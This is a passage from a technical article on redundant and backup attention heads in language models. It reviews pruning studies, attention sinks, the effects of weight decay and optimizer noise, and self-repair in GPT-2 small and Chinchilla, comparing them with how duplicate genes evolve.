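In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) therefore remove whole groups. They test which groups raise the model's perplexity least when deleted, remove a batch of them, and repeat the test on what remains. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The method first prunes the feedforward blocks and adjusts their remaining weights to compensate.

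Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights raised its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 6.4 to 11.8, and removing half raised it to 39.3. The same cuts raised the larger Qwen3-32B's perplexity from 7.6 to 9.1 and 15.2. Accuracy fell more severely. With half its weights removed, Qwen3-14B dropped from 77.3% to 23.8% on MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

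Most of this damage probably comes from the feedforward blocks. The number of head groups to remove follows from a formula:

$$K \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(L\, s^{\,F/(1.5A)}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups per layer, $L$ the number of layers, $s$ the fraction of weights to remove, and $F/A$ the ratio of feedforward to attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 groups each, and its $F/A$ is 4.2. For $s = 0.5$ the formula gives 40 of 256 groups, or 16%. A model can lose half its weights while keeping 84% of its heads, so reported pruning percentages are a poor measure of how many heads are redundant.

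### Redundant for one text and not another

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) pruned only heads in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They froze all the weights of GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and trained an on-off gate for each of its 1,200 heads. The objective rewarded closing gates as long as the loss on WikiText-103, another collection of Wikipedia articles, did not rise.

The procedure closed 729 gates, or 61%. Perplexity on separate WikiText articles fell from 10.08 to 9.16, so the model predicted this text better without those heads. Removing 729 heads at random raised perplexity to 147, so the choice of heads mattered.

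The team also tested whether the pruned model could still recite its training data. They gave it the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued it word for word for another 32. The intact model reproduced 5,540 passages and the pruned one 473, a fall of 91.5%. Removing the 729 heads improved the model's WikiText score, but the model needed many of them to recite memorized passages.

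Verbatim recall is an unusually sensitive measure because a single wrong token counts as failure. If errors were independent, a 7.4% chance of a mistake at each token would cut the count this much, since $0.926^{32}$ is about 0.085. Random pruning reduced recitation even further, to 330 passages, so the result doesn't identify a special set of memory heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across many heads.

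The choice of benchmark also changed which heads looked redundant. When the team fitted the gates to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed a different set of 558 heads. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 61.3% to 61.5%, and the number of recited passages fell to 1,133. The team scored each pruned model only on the benchmark used to fit its gates, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the network to one kind of text.

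Training minimizes the loss on the training text, which includes the memorized passages. A head that helps recite them lowers that loss, so it receives a gradient that keeps it from decaying, even if it makes Wikipedia articles harder to predict. Geneticists face the same problem when a yeast gene seems dispensable in standard growth conditions but matters during starvation.

### Heads that attend to the first token

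The best candidates for pseudogenes are heads that place nearly all their attention on the first token of the text, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker that carries no meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. Because attention weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. If the vector it copies from the sink is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing.

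*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. In its artificial text, each character usually depended only on the one before it, a pattern the feedforward block could learn. But each of three trigger characters was followed by a copy of the character before it. The trained head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and to the first token everywhere else.

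Two changes reinforce each other during training. Once the first token's value vector is small, attending to it does less harm than attending to other tokens, so attention shifts there. As attention concentrates on it, whatever remains of its value vector affects almost every position, and the gradient shrinks it further. In a simplified version with a small, fixed value vector, Guo and colleagues proved that the first token's attention score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. With $n$ other tokens scoring zero, the attention left for them is roughly

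$$\frac{n}{n + \sqrt{t}}$$

Once the sink dominates, reducing this remainder tenfold takes about a hundred times as long, so the head's contribution becomes small but never quite reaches zero.

When the team replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the attention weights to sum to one, the model still learned the task but formed no sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports a related result from another artificial task. A head in that task could stay silent either by using a sink or by making the vectors it read cancel out, and training settled on a sink.

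Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo show a similar sequence. In layer 24, average attention to the first token and the full stop of a short test prompt quickly rose above 90%. The value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

### Dead, or idle on some inputs?

A pseudogene is nonfunctional in every tissue, but an attention head can be idle on some text and active on other text. Guo and colleagues found such a head in Llama 2. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 in layer 16 attends to the first token, and removing it hardly changes the loss. On computer code, it attends to other tokens, and removing it raises the loss considerably. They chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, but report that many others also depend on context.

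Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for idle heads in 14 models from three families. They tried 12 ways of scoring inactivity, set the selected heads' outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could zero about 12% of heads while staying within one percentage point of the original accuracy. They selected the heads afresh for every input, so 12% is the share idle on a given input, and the same heads could not necessarily be deleted permanently.

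Attention to the first token was a poor guide to whether a head was inactive. Used alone, it identified fewer than 5% of heads as removable on average. The gap between it and the best measure was widest in the OLMo 2 family, where the best measure identified 19.5% of one model's heads as removable and first-token attention identified only 1.5%. The most reliable measure was the size of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer. A head can attend strongly to the first token and still produce useful output, or produce almost no output while spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors.

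The location of the apparently idle heads also depended on the measure. In one OLMo 2 model, the heads identified by first-token attention were mostly in later layers on MMLU and largely in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When idleness was measured by output size, each layer's share of idle heads was similar across datasets. This is some evidence that idleness is stable, but it doesn't show that the same heads are idle each time.

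Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, come closer to the pseudogene view. They scored every head by its average attention to the first token on MMLU questions. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, and removing any one of them hardly affected MMLU accuracy. In one model, heads seemed to keep the same attention pattern whatever the input, but they describe this as an impression that needs rigorous testing.

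Their results from removing heads together make it doubtful that the heads are permanently idle. The table gives scores before and after they permanently removed the strongest sink heads, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. The first column averages eight multiple-choice tests, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
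| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.491 → 0.445 | 0.366 → 0.329 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 |

The heads look useless on multiple-choice questions, but without them Qwen3-4B loses almost two thirds of its accuracy in mathematics. One explanation is that some of these heads become active during calculation, as the Llama 2 head does on code. Another is that each head contributes a little everywhere, so removing them causes small errors that add up over a long answer. An extra 1% risk of a fatal mistake per token would leave only 37% of 100-token answers intact, which matches the share of its original accuracy that Qwen3-4B kept. The heads are not dead under either explanation, but distinguishing between the two would require recording the heads' outputs while the model solves math problems.

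A better genetic comparison is a gene that is switched off in some tissues and on in others. A head can switch off for one word by attending to the first token, then switch on again for the next. Some newer models have an explicit outlet for surplus attention, similar to the extra softmax term described earlier, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token still receives substantial attention in some of them, such as DeepSeek-V4. Punctuation can also serve as a local sink. Counting only the heads that use one of these outlets will therefore miss some idle heads.

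### What would make an unneeded head decay

Suppose a head does become useless on all training text, so that its weights get no gradient. With the settings of the earlier example (a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1), the fraction of each weight left after 100,000 steps is

$$(1 - 0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

The head's output shrinks even faster, because models usually store $W_{OV}$ as the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. If each matrix shrinks to 5% of its original size, their product shrinks to 0.25%. But most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero, it averages half its starting value, so about 22% of each matrix remains, or 5% of the product.

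Real gradients are rarely exactly zero, however. An idle head gets small, random gradients that average out to nothing, but the Adam family of optimizers, which includes AdamW, takes steps that depend little on the size of the gradient, so the head's weights keep moving. If the noise is independent from step to step, each step adds about $\eta^2$ to the variance of the weight, and weight decay removes a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of that variance. The two balance when

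$$\text{typical size} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0003}{0.2}} \approx 0.039$$

Language model weights commonly start at a size of about 0.02, so a useless weight could end up larger than it began. Weight decay would shrink it toward zero only if its gradients were exactly zero or much smaller than the tiny constant in the optimizer's denominator. Otherwise, the weight would drift at random, like a pseudogene's sequence, without disappearing.

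Sink heads are quiet for a different reason. In Guo and colleagues' proof, which does not include weight decay, the head learns to attend to the sink because writing anything else would raise the loss. Unlike a pseudogene, which stays silent without upkeep, a sink head needs large query and key weights to keep its attention on the sink.

Weight decay can therefore make such a head noisier. To keep 95% of its attention on the first of 1,000 tokens, a head has to score that token about 9.85 higher than each of the others. If its query and key matrices both shrink by 5%, which takes about 1,700 steps of decay alone, the lead falls to 8.89 and the attention on other tokens rises from 5% to 12%. Models that normalize queries and keys separately are less prone to this. The gradient then has to restore the lead, so a kind of selection keeps the head idle.

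Sok and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether idleness leads to decay. If it did, the strongest sink heads should also have the smallest weights. The team compared the heads selected by their sink score with those selected by weight size, at a pruning ratio of 25%. Across four models, 11–17% of the heads chosen by either criterion were chosen by both, while two unrelated selections of that size would overlap by about 14%. With a criterion that also accounts for activity, the overlap was 38–49%. Sink heads thus tend to be quiet without having unusually small weights, as expected if they are silenced by attention rather than by decay. A stronger test would follow the weights of individual heads across checkpoints.

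### One head or two

Weight decay also affects whether two heads keep sharing a function. When two copies differ only in their output weights, an even split minimizes the sum of squared weights, as the earlier example of copied units showed. In a whole head, all four matrices can adjust, which changes the result.

Suppose a job needs an attention strength of 1 and an output strength of 1, and each strength is the product of two weights. The penalty for a product of $c$ is smallest when both weights are $\sqrt{c}$, which gives a total of $2c$. One head doing the job alone has a penalty of 2 for attention and 2 for output, or 4 in all. If two heads share the job equally, each needs only half the output strength, so its output penalty falls to 1. But each still has to find the right token, so its attention penalty stays at 2. The total penalty for the two heads is 6.

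An even split is also unstable under this penalty. If one head attends slightly more sharply than the other, moving output strength to it produces the same signal with smaller weights, and the other head's attention becomes less worth maintaining. Ward and Durrett described a similar disadvantage for subfunctionalized gene pairs, which have to keep two coding regions intact where a single gene needs one.

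The calculation leaves out anything a second head might add. Several induction heads lower the loss further than one does, and that benefit can easily exceed a small penalty. AdamW also doesn't minimize exactly this sum, because it applies the decay separately from the gradient. Still, when two heads contribute the same thing, weight decay should favour losing one of them, because the duplicate adds to the penalty. A spare gene, by contrast, can be lost even if keeping it does no harm.

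### When noise removes a useful unit

Gradient noise can also eliminate units, without any weight decay. Chen, Kunin and colleagues' theory of stochastic collapse covers units that noise pulls to zero as well as units that it pulls together. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both small, the gradient on each is small too, because it is proportional to the other. Noise then acts on the unit's strength $w$ by multiplying it:

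$$w \leftarrow \bigl(1 + \eta(c \pm \sigma)\bigr)\,w$$

Here $c$ is the average push away from zero, which is positive if the unit is useful, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, with either sign equally likely. For small steps, the logarithm of $w$ changes on average by

$$\eta c - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\sigma^2$$

The unit collapses if $\eta\sigma^2 > 2c$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 2$, each step multiplies $w$ by either 1.21 or 0.81. The average factor is 1.01, but one step of each kind leaves 98% of $w$, and after 500 steps a typical unit has less than 1% of its original $w$. At half the learning rate, growth and shrinkage balance, and at a quarter of it the unit grows.

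This is the closest counterpart in training to genetic drift. A slightly useful unit dies out because noise outweighs its benefit, just as chance can eliminate a slightly beneficial gene variant from a small population. A high learning rate corresponds to a small population, although all the units share the same noise.

It is unclear whether heads collapse in this way. The argument holds only if the noise fades as the weights approach zero, which happens with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales small gradients, so the noise can stay strong and push a fading head's weights away from zero. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, may therefore protect idle heads from both weight decay and stochastic collapse.

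## Ablation studies of backup heads

Pruning can remove a head that matters only when another head is missing, because heads are usually tested in an intact model. To find these backup heads, researchers remove the heads that normally do a job and see which others then contribute more. The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

### The name-moving circuit

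In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind, built from 15 templates with varying names, places and objects, and stopped each one just before the final name. They measured the margin, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 such sentences the margin averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

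As in the Pythia models, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head) do most of the copying. On average, these primary name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When the team passed the vectors of many names through each head's $W_{OV}$, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for the primary name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

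Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same names but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they reduce the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

The team then ablated all three primary heads at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name to predict but kept the rest. The margin fell by only 5%. Several other heads now had a larger direct effect on the margin, and the team labelled eight of them backup name movers, using a cut-off of at least a 2% effect that they describe as arbitrary.

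The backups differ considerably in what they do while the primaries are present.

| Backup heads | Where they attend in the intact model | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly the correct name, like the primaries | The correct name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Both names about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | Mainly the first "John" | Mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Unclear, because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions |

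Only half of the backup heads look like spare copies of a primary head. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 raise the wrong name as much as the right one, and 11.2 favours the wrong one. These three are degenerate in the sense introduced earlier, because they can help with the same task but are not interchangeable with the primaries.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the primaries and in an earlier layer than the third. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so removing the primaries cannot change what these two heads write. Their effect on the margin can grow only if later components respond differently to the same output. At most six of the eight can therefore be backups in the stricter sense of writing something different when a primary is missing.

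### Measuring every head twice

A perfectly dormant backup can look just like a useless head in the intact model, as the earlier construction with output $q + (1-q)a$ showed. The gradient doesn't distinguish them either, because the derivative with respect to the backup's activity $a$ is $1-q$, which is zero while the primary is present.

Gong and colleagues get around this by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primaries. Let $z_M$ be the logits after removing a set of heads $M$, with $z_0$ for the intact model. For a set of primaries $S$ and a candidate $u$, the two effects are

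$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

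Removing all the primary heads together also reveals backups that pairwise tests would miss. Suppose a task needs any one of three heads, A, B or C. Removing C with either A or B does no harm, so C's contribution shows only when A and B are both gone. Similarly, some overlaps between yeast genes appear only in triple mutants. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, in pairs, triples and larger groups.

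The method was tested on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three primaries, with the eight documented backups as the correct answers. The reported score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Ranking the heads at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
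| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth score, counting only pairwise interactions | 0.927 |
| Full growth score | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two conditions. Interactions among larger groups of heads add little, so few of these backup heads depend on several primary heads being absent at once.

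To test whether the result simply reflected damage to the model, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for 16 that matched the primaries in depth, harm to the margin and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the primaries gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the primaries.

Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups. Some of the other four may also be backups, since the cut-off behind the labels is arbitrary. Gong and colleagues built a second list from attention patterns and small direct contributions, without removing any primary head, and it included two heads missing from the original eight, 11.1 and 11.6.

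The score is weaker at predicting how much each head helps. To measure this, the team removed the primary heads and fixed one other head's output at its value in the intact model, so that the head could not respond to the removal. They tested four kinds of primary head on three forms of prompt each. The score correlated positively with the resulting damage in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

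### A double deletion for heads

Gong and colleagues also compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and used a single sentence template. The margin with no heads removed was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
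| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. The excess appears only when both groups are removed, since removing either group alone does slightly less damage than the sum for its individual heads.

If we treat the margin as fitness, we can compare ablations the way geneticists compare single and double gene deletions in yeast. Removing the primary heads leaves 89% of the original margin, and removing the backup heads leaves 88%. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would leave the product, 79%, but it leaves only 49%. By the geneticists' criterion, this larger loss means the two groups are redundant.

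The margin on one kind of sentence is a poor measure of fitness, though. Gradient descent responds to the loss on all the training text, and these heads may do different work on other text. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant in a narrow slice of the data. Even on this task, other parts of the model also contribute, since the model still picks the right name in 71% of sentences without the eleven heads.

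### Backups and erasers

Excess damage from deleting two heads together does not establish that one can replace the other, because a head that partly cancels the primary head's work produces the same excess. To illustrate, we can compare two kinds of later head when the primary adds 10 to the margin.

| Later head | Intact | Without the primary | Without the later head | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
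| Backup (adds 7 only if the primary is missing) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Eraser (subtracts 7 only if the primary is present) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In both rows, removing the primary head takes away a contribution of 10 but lowers the margin by only 3, and removing both heads together lowers it by 7 more than the sum of the single effects. But the eraser cannot perform the primary's function; it only stops opposing the primary's signal once that signal is gone.

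Two further measurements distinguish backup heads from erasers. Removing a backup from the intact model does little or no harm, while removing an eraser improves the margin. Removing the primary head increases a backup's own effect from 0 to 7 and reduces an eraser's from 7 to 0. Gong and colleagues' score therefore ranks backups high and erasers low.

GPT-2 small seems to contain both. The table gives the direct contributions to the margin that Gong and colleagues measured for each group of heads.

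| Heads | Intact model | Primaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 others | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The documented backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17, so the backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation. The backups did have a causal effect, since the margin fell by a further 0.57 when the team removed the primaries and froze the backups at their intact outputs.

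Part of the remaining compensation probably comes from the negative name movers. After removing the primary name movers, Wang and colleagues found that both negative heads opposed the correct name less, and that 10.7 even began to support it slightly. McDougall and colleagues (2023) explained the behaviour of 10.7 as copy suppression, in which the head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is already predicting. Without the primary name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before 10.7 acts, so the head has less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe this as a partial explanation of the circuit's backup behaviour.

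The two kinds of head are easy to confuse. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the correct name rose, which is close to how Wang and colleagues first found the backups. This ranking recovered the labels even better, with an AUC of 0.971, but its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which is not a backup.

### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed.

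"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" (McGrath et al., 2023) gives examples in which ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. It also reports that late feedforward blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports that answer is ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

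After ablations in early layers, other attention layers accounted for much of the response. At layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution predicted the response best, nearly all of the response came from feedforward blocks that erased less than they had before the ablation. Much of the repair in this model therefore didn't require spare heads.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which would have rewarded the network for working with parts missing. Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without any form of dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still make backups more common. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient updates occasionally break a component, creating a "natural dropout" during training.

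### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda moved from selected tasks to ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

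Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but for the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on the next. For some heads with large contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relation to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

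They found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In Pythia, attention and feedforward blocks run in parallel, so nothing comes after these heads except the final normalization and the conversion to logits. The normalization divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $r$ is the old divisor over the new one, $\ell$ the original logit and $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct contribution, then

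$$\Delta\text{logit} = (r-1)\,\ell + r\,\Delta d$$

If ablating a head that contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15 also shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $r = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been recovered, though no other part of the network has taken over its function.

On the tokens where a head contributed most, normalization made up for about 30% of its contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the repair, which would be a smaller amount. Either way, normalization does not explain the backups in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues fixed the divisors at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

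Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons in the last feedforward block. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution. In the small Pythia model that Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, these neurons usually opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation, so they were erasers. The helpful neurons also varied with the text, and none was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

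### Turning the signal down gradually

Deleting a component tests only one strength of intervention, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one whose output always varies with that signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Their main experiments tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted.

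In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. If such a core neuron has activity $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the team set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activity. At $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activity that belongs to the partner statement.

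On this scale, an ordinary ablation can be much stronger than it seems. If the two activities are 3 and 1, the formula becomes $2 + \lambda$, and setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, well past the values that remove the signal ($\lambda = 0$) or reverse it ($\lambda = -1$). The same ablation would give a different $\lambda$ for a different pair of statements, which may account for some of the noise in studies of self-repair.

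The team then measured the contribution $E$ of later neurons and similar small components at each strength. They replaced the component's activity with its value on the partner statement, where they had adjusted the core to match, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the right answer. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the results lay close to a straight line:

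$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and one with positive $\gamma$ a relay. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B illustrates the pattern. On true statements, $b$ is about −0.33 and $\gamma$ about −0.73, so the neuron's contribution rises from −1.06 in the intact model to −0.33 at $\lambda = 0$ and +0.40 at $\lambda = -1$. Removing the core's signal eliminates most of the negative contribution, but only reversing the signal makes the contribution positive. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would see a rise of 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup.

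The straight line is an approximation. It predicted measurements at $\lambda = \pm 0.5$, which were not used in the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's error on a statistical measure. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. The response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$.

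They also found signs of the coupling in the weights. A later component's slope tended to be steeper when the directions it reads more closely matched the direction a core neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports their central claim that the network's capacity to compensate is fixed and does not arise in response to damage.

### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

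Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-moving circuit. They varied two of the primary heads, 9.6 and 9.9, using pairs of sentences with the names swapped, and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven fit the line with a reliable slope, which was negative in every case.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope $\gamma$ | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
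| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, though not one of the original eight | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Primary | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

The copy-suppression head has the largest slope, seven times that of the next head. Head 11.10 had a curved response because it depends on the primary heads largely through 10.7. When the team also controlled 10.7, the response became linear.

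Among the six original backups in the table, those least like the primaries have the steepest slopes. Heads 11.2, 10.2 and 11.9, which attend to the wrong name at least as much as the right one, have slopes from −0.127 to −0.018. The three that resemble the primaries have slopes from −0.018 to −0.004. Six heads are too few for a firm conclusion, but among them, similarity to a primary did not predict a stronger response.

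The count of seven is also somewhat sensitive to how the analysis is done. When the team left the intact model's measurements out of the fit, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8, which the intervention cannot affect, now did. With a different reference activity, all ten qualified.

### Dormant backup or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the seven heads already opposed the primaries before any ablation, and that the apparent backup is the release of this opposition. That holds for head 10.7, but a negative slope alone does not establish it for the rest. An idle head that becomes useful as the signal falls, with its contribution going from 0 to 1 to 2, has a slope of −1. So does a harmful head that becomes idle, going from −2 to −1 to 0. Head 10.0, for example, has a negative slope but is one of the three main supporters of the correct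 name.

The backup heads' contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, and for the group as a whole it is positive. The backups add 0.57 to the margin while the primary heads are present, and removing all the backups lowers the margin by 0.30. Individual backups may still reduce the margin in favor of the correct name, most plausibly head 11.2.

The two accounts agree more closely on the shape of the response than their vocabulary suggests. Gong and colleagues also weakened the primaries in steps of 25%. The size of the backups' output, relative to the intact model, rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. These increases are almost equal, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. The real backups are quiet, but "dormant" overstates their inactivity. Both descriptions fit a quiet head whose contribution rises steadily as the primaries weaken.

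The studies conflict over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when they removed the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head. They did not remove the third primary head, 10.0, but that cannot explain the difference, since 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6 and so cannot affect its output.

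The type of intervention is a likelier explanation. Exchanging the names changes which name the primaries copy, but even at $\lambda = -1$ they still copy the wrong name at full strength. A backup that responds when no name has been copied would therefore not respond. Zeroing the primaries removes the name. One could test this explanation by varying the strength of the primaries' output and the choice of name separately. If head 10.6 responds to strength alone, then the dose scale does not detect a kind of backup that deletion reveals.

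Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation of this kind for at least some heads. They suggest that an earlier part of the network produces a signal that a name is needed, and that the first capable head supplies the name and removes the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Consistent with this, backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the primary heads normally read. They also note that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to undergo repair, which is evidence against the idea as a general rule.

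### Comparison with the fates of genes

The backup heads in GPT-2 small most resemble the overlap that Krakauer and Nowak describe as a by-product, in which a gene survives because of its own essential function and can also stand in for another. Rushing and Nanda observed the backups copying names in more general text. If they are needed there, training maintains their ability to copy names, and the model can also use it when the primary heads fail on sentences about Mary and John. This would explain why the backups keep this ability despite contributing so little on those sentences. The explanation still needs a measurement of how much the loss on general text rises without the backups.

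Insurance is a less convincing explanation, because the Chinchilla model compensated for ablation even though it was trained without dropout, which would have caused regular failures. There is no good case for subfunctionalization either. The primary and backup heads might have divided name copying between different kinds of text, but these studies examine only fully trained models, so they cannot establish that each head once copied names in all of them.

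Heads that suppress a name, such as 10.7, do not match any of the classic fates of duplicate genes. Head 10.7 is not a spare copy of a primary name-copying head, because it has the opposite effect on the same name. If 10.7 copied names in earlier checkpoints and later came to suppress them while other heads kept copying, that would resemble neofunctionalization. Without evidence of such a change, gene regulation is the better biological parallel. A repressor that responds to a gene's product becomes less active as the product runs low, which makes the loss of one gene copy less damaging, although the repressor cannot replace that copy.
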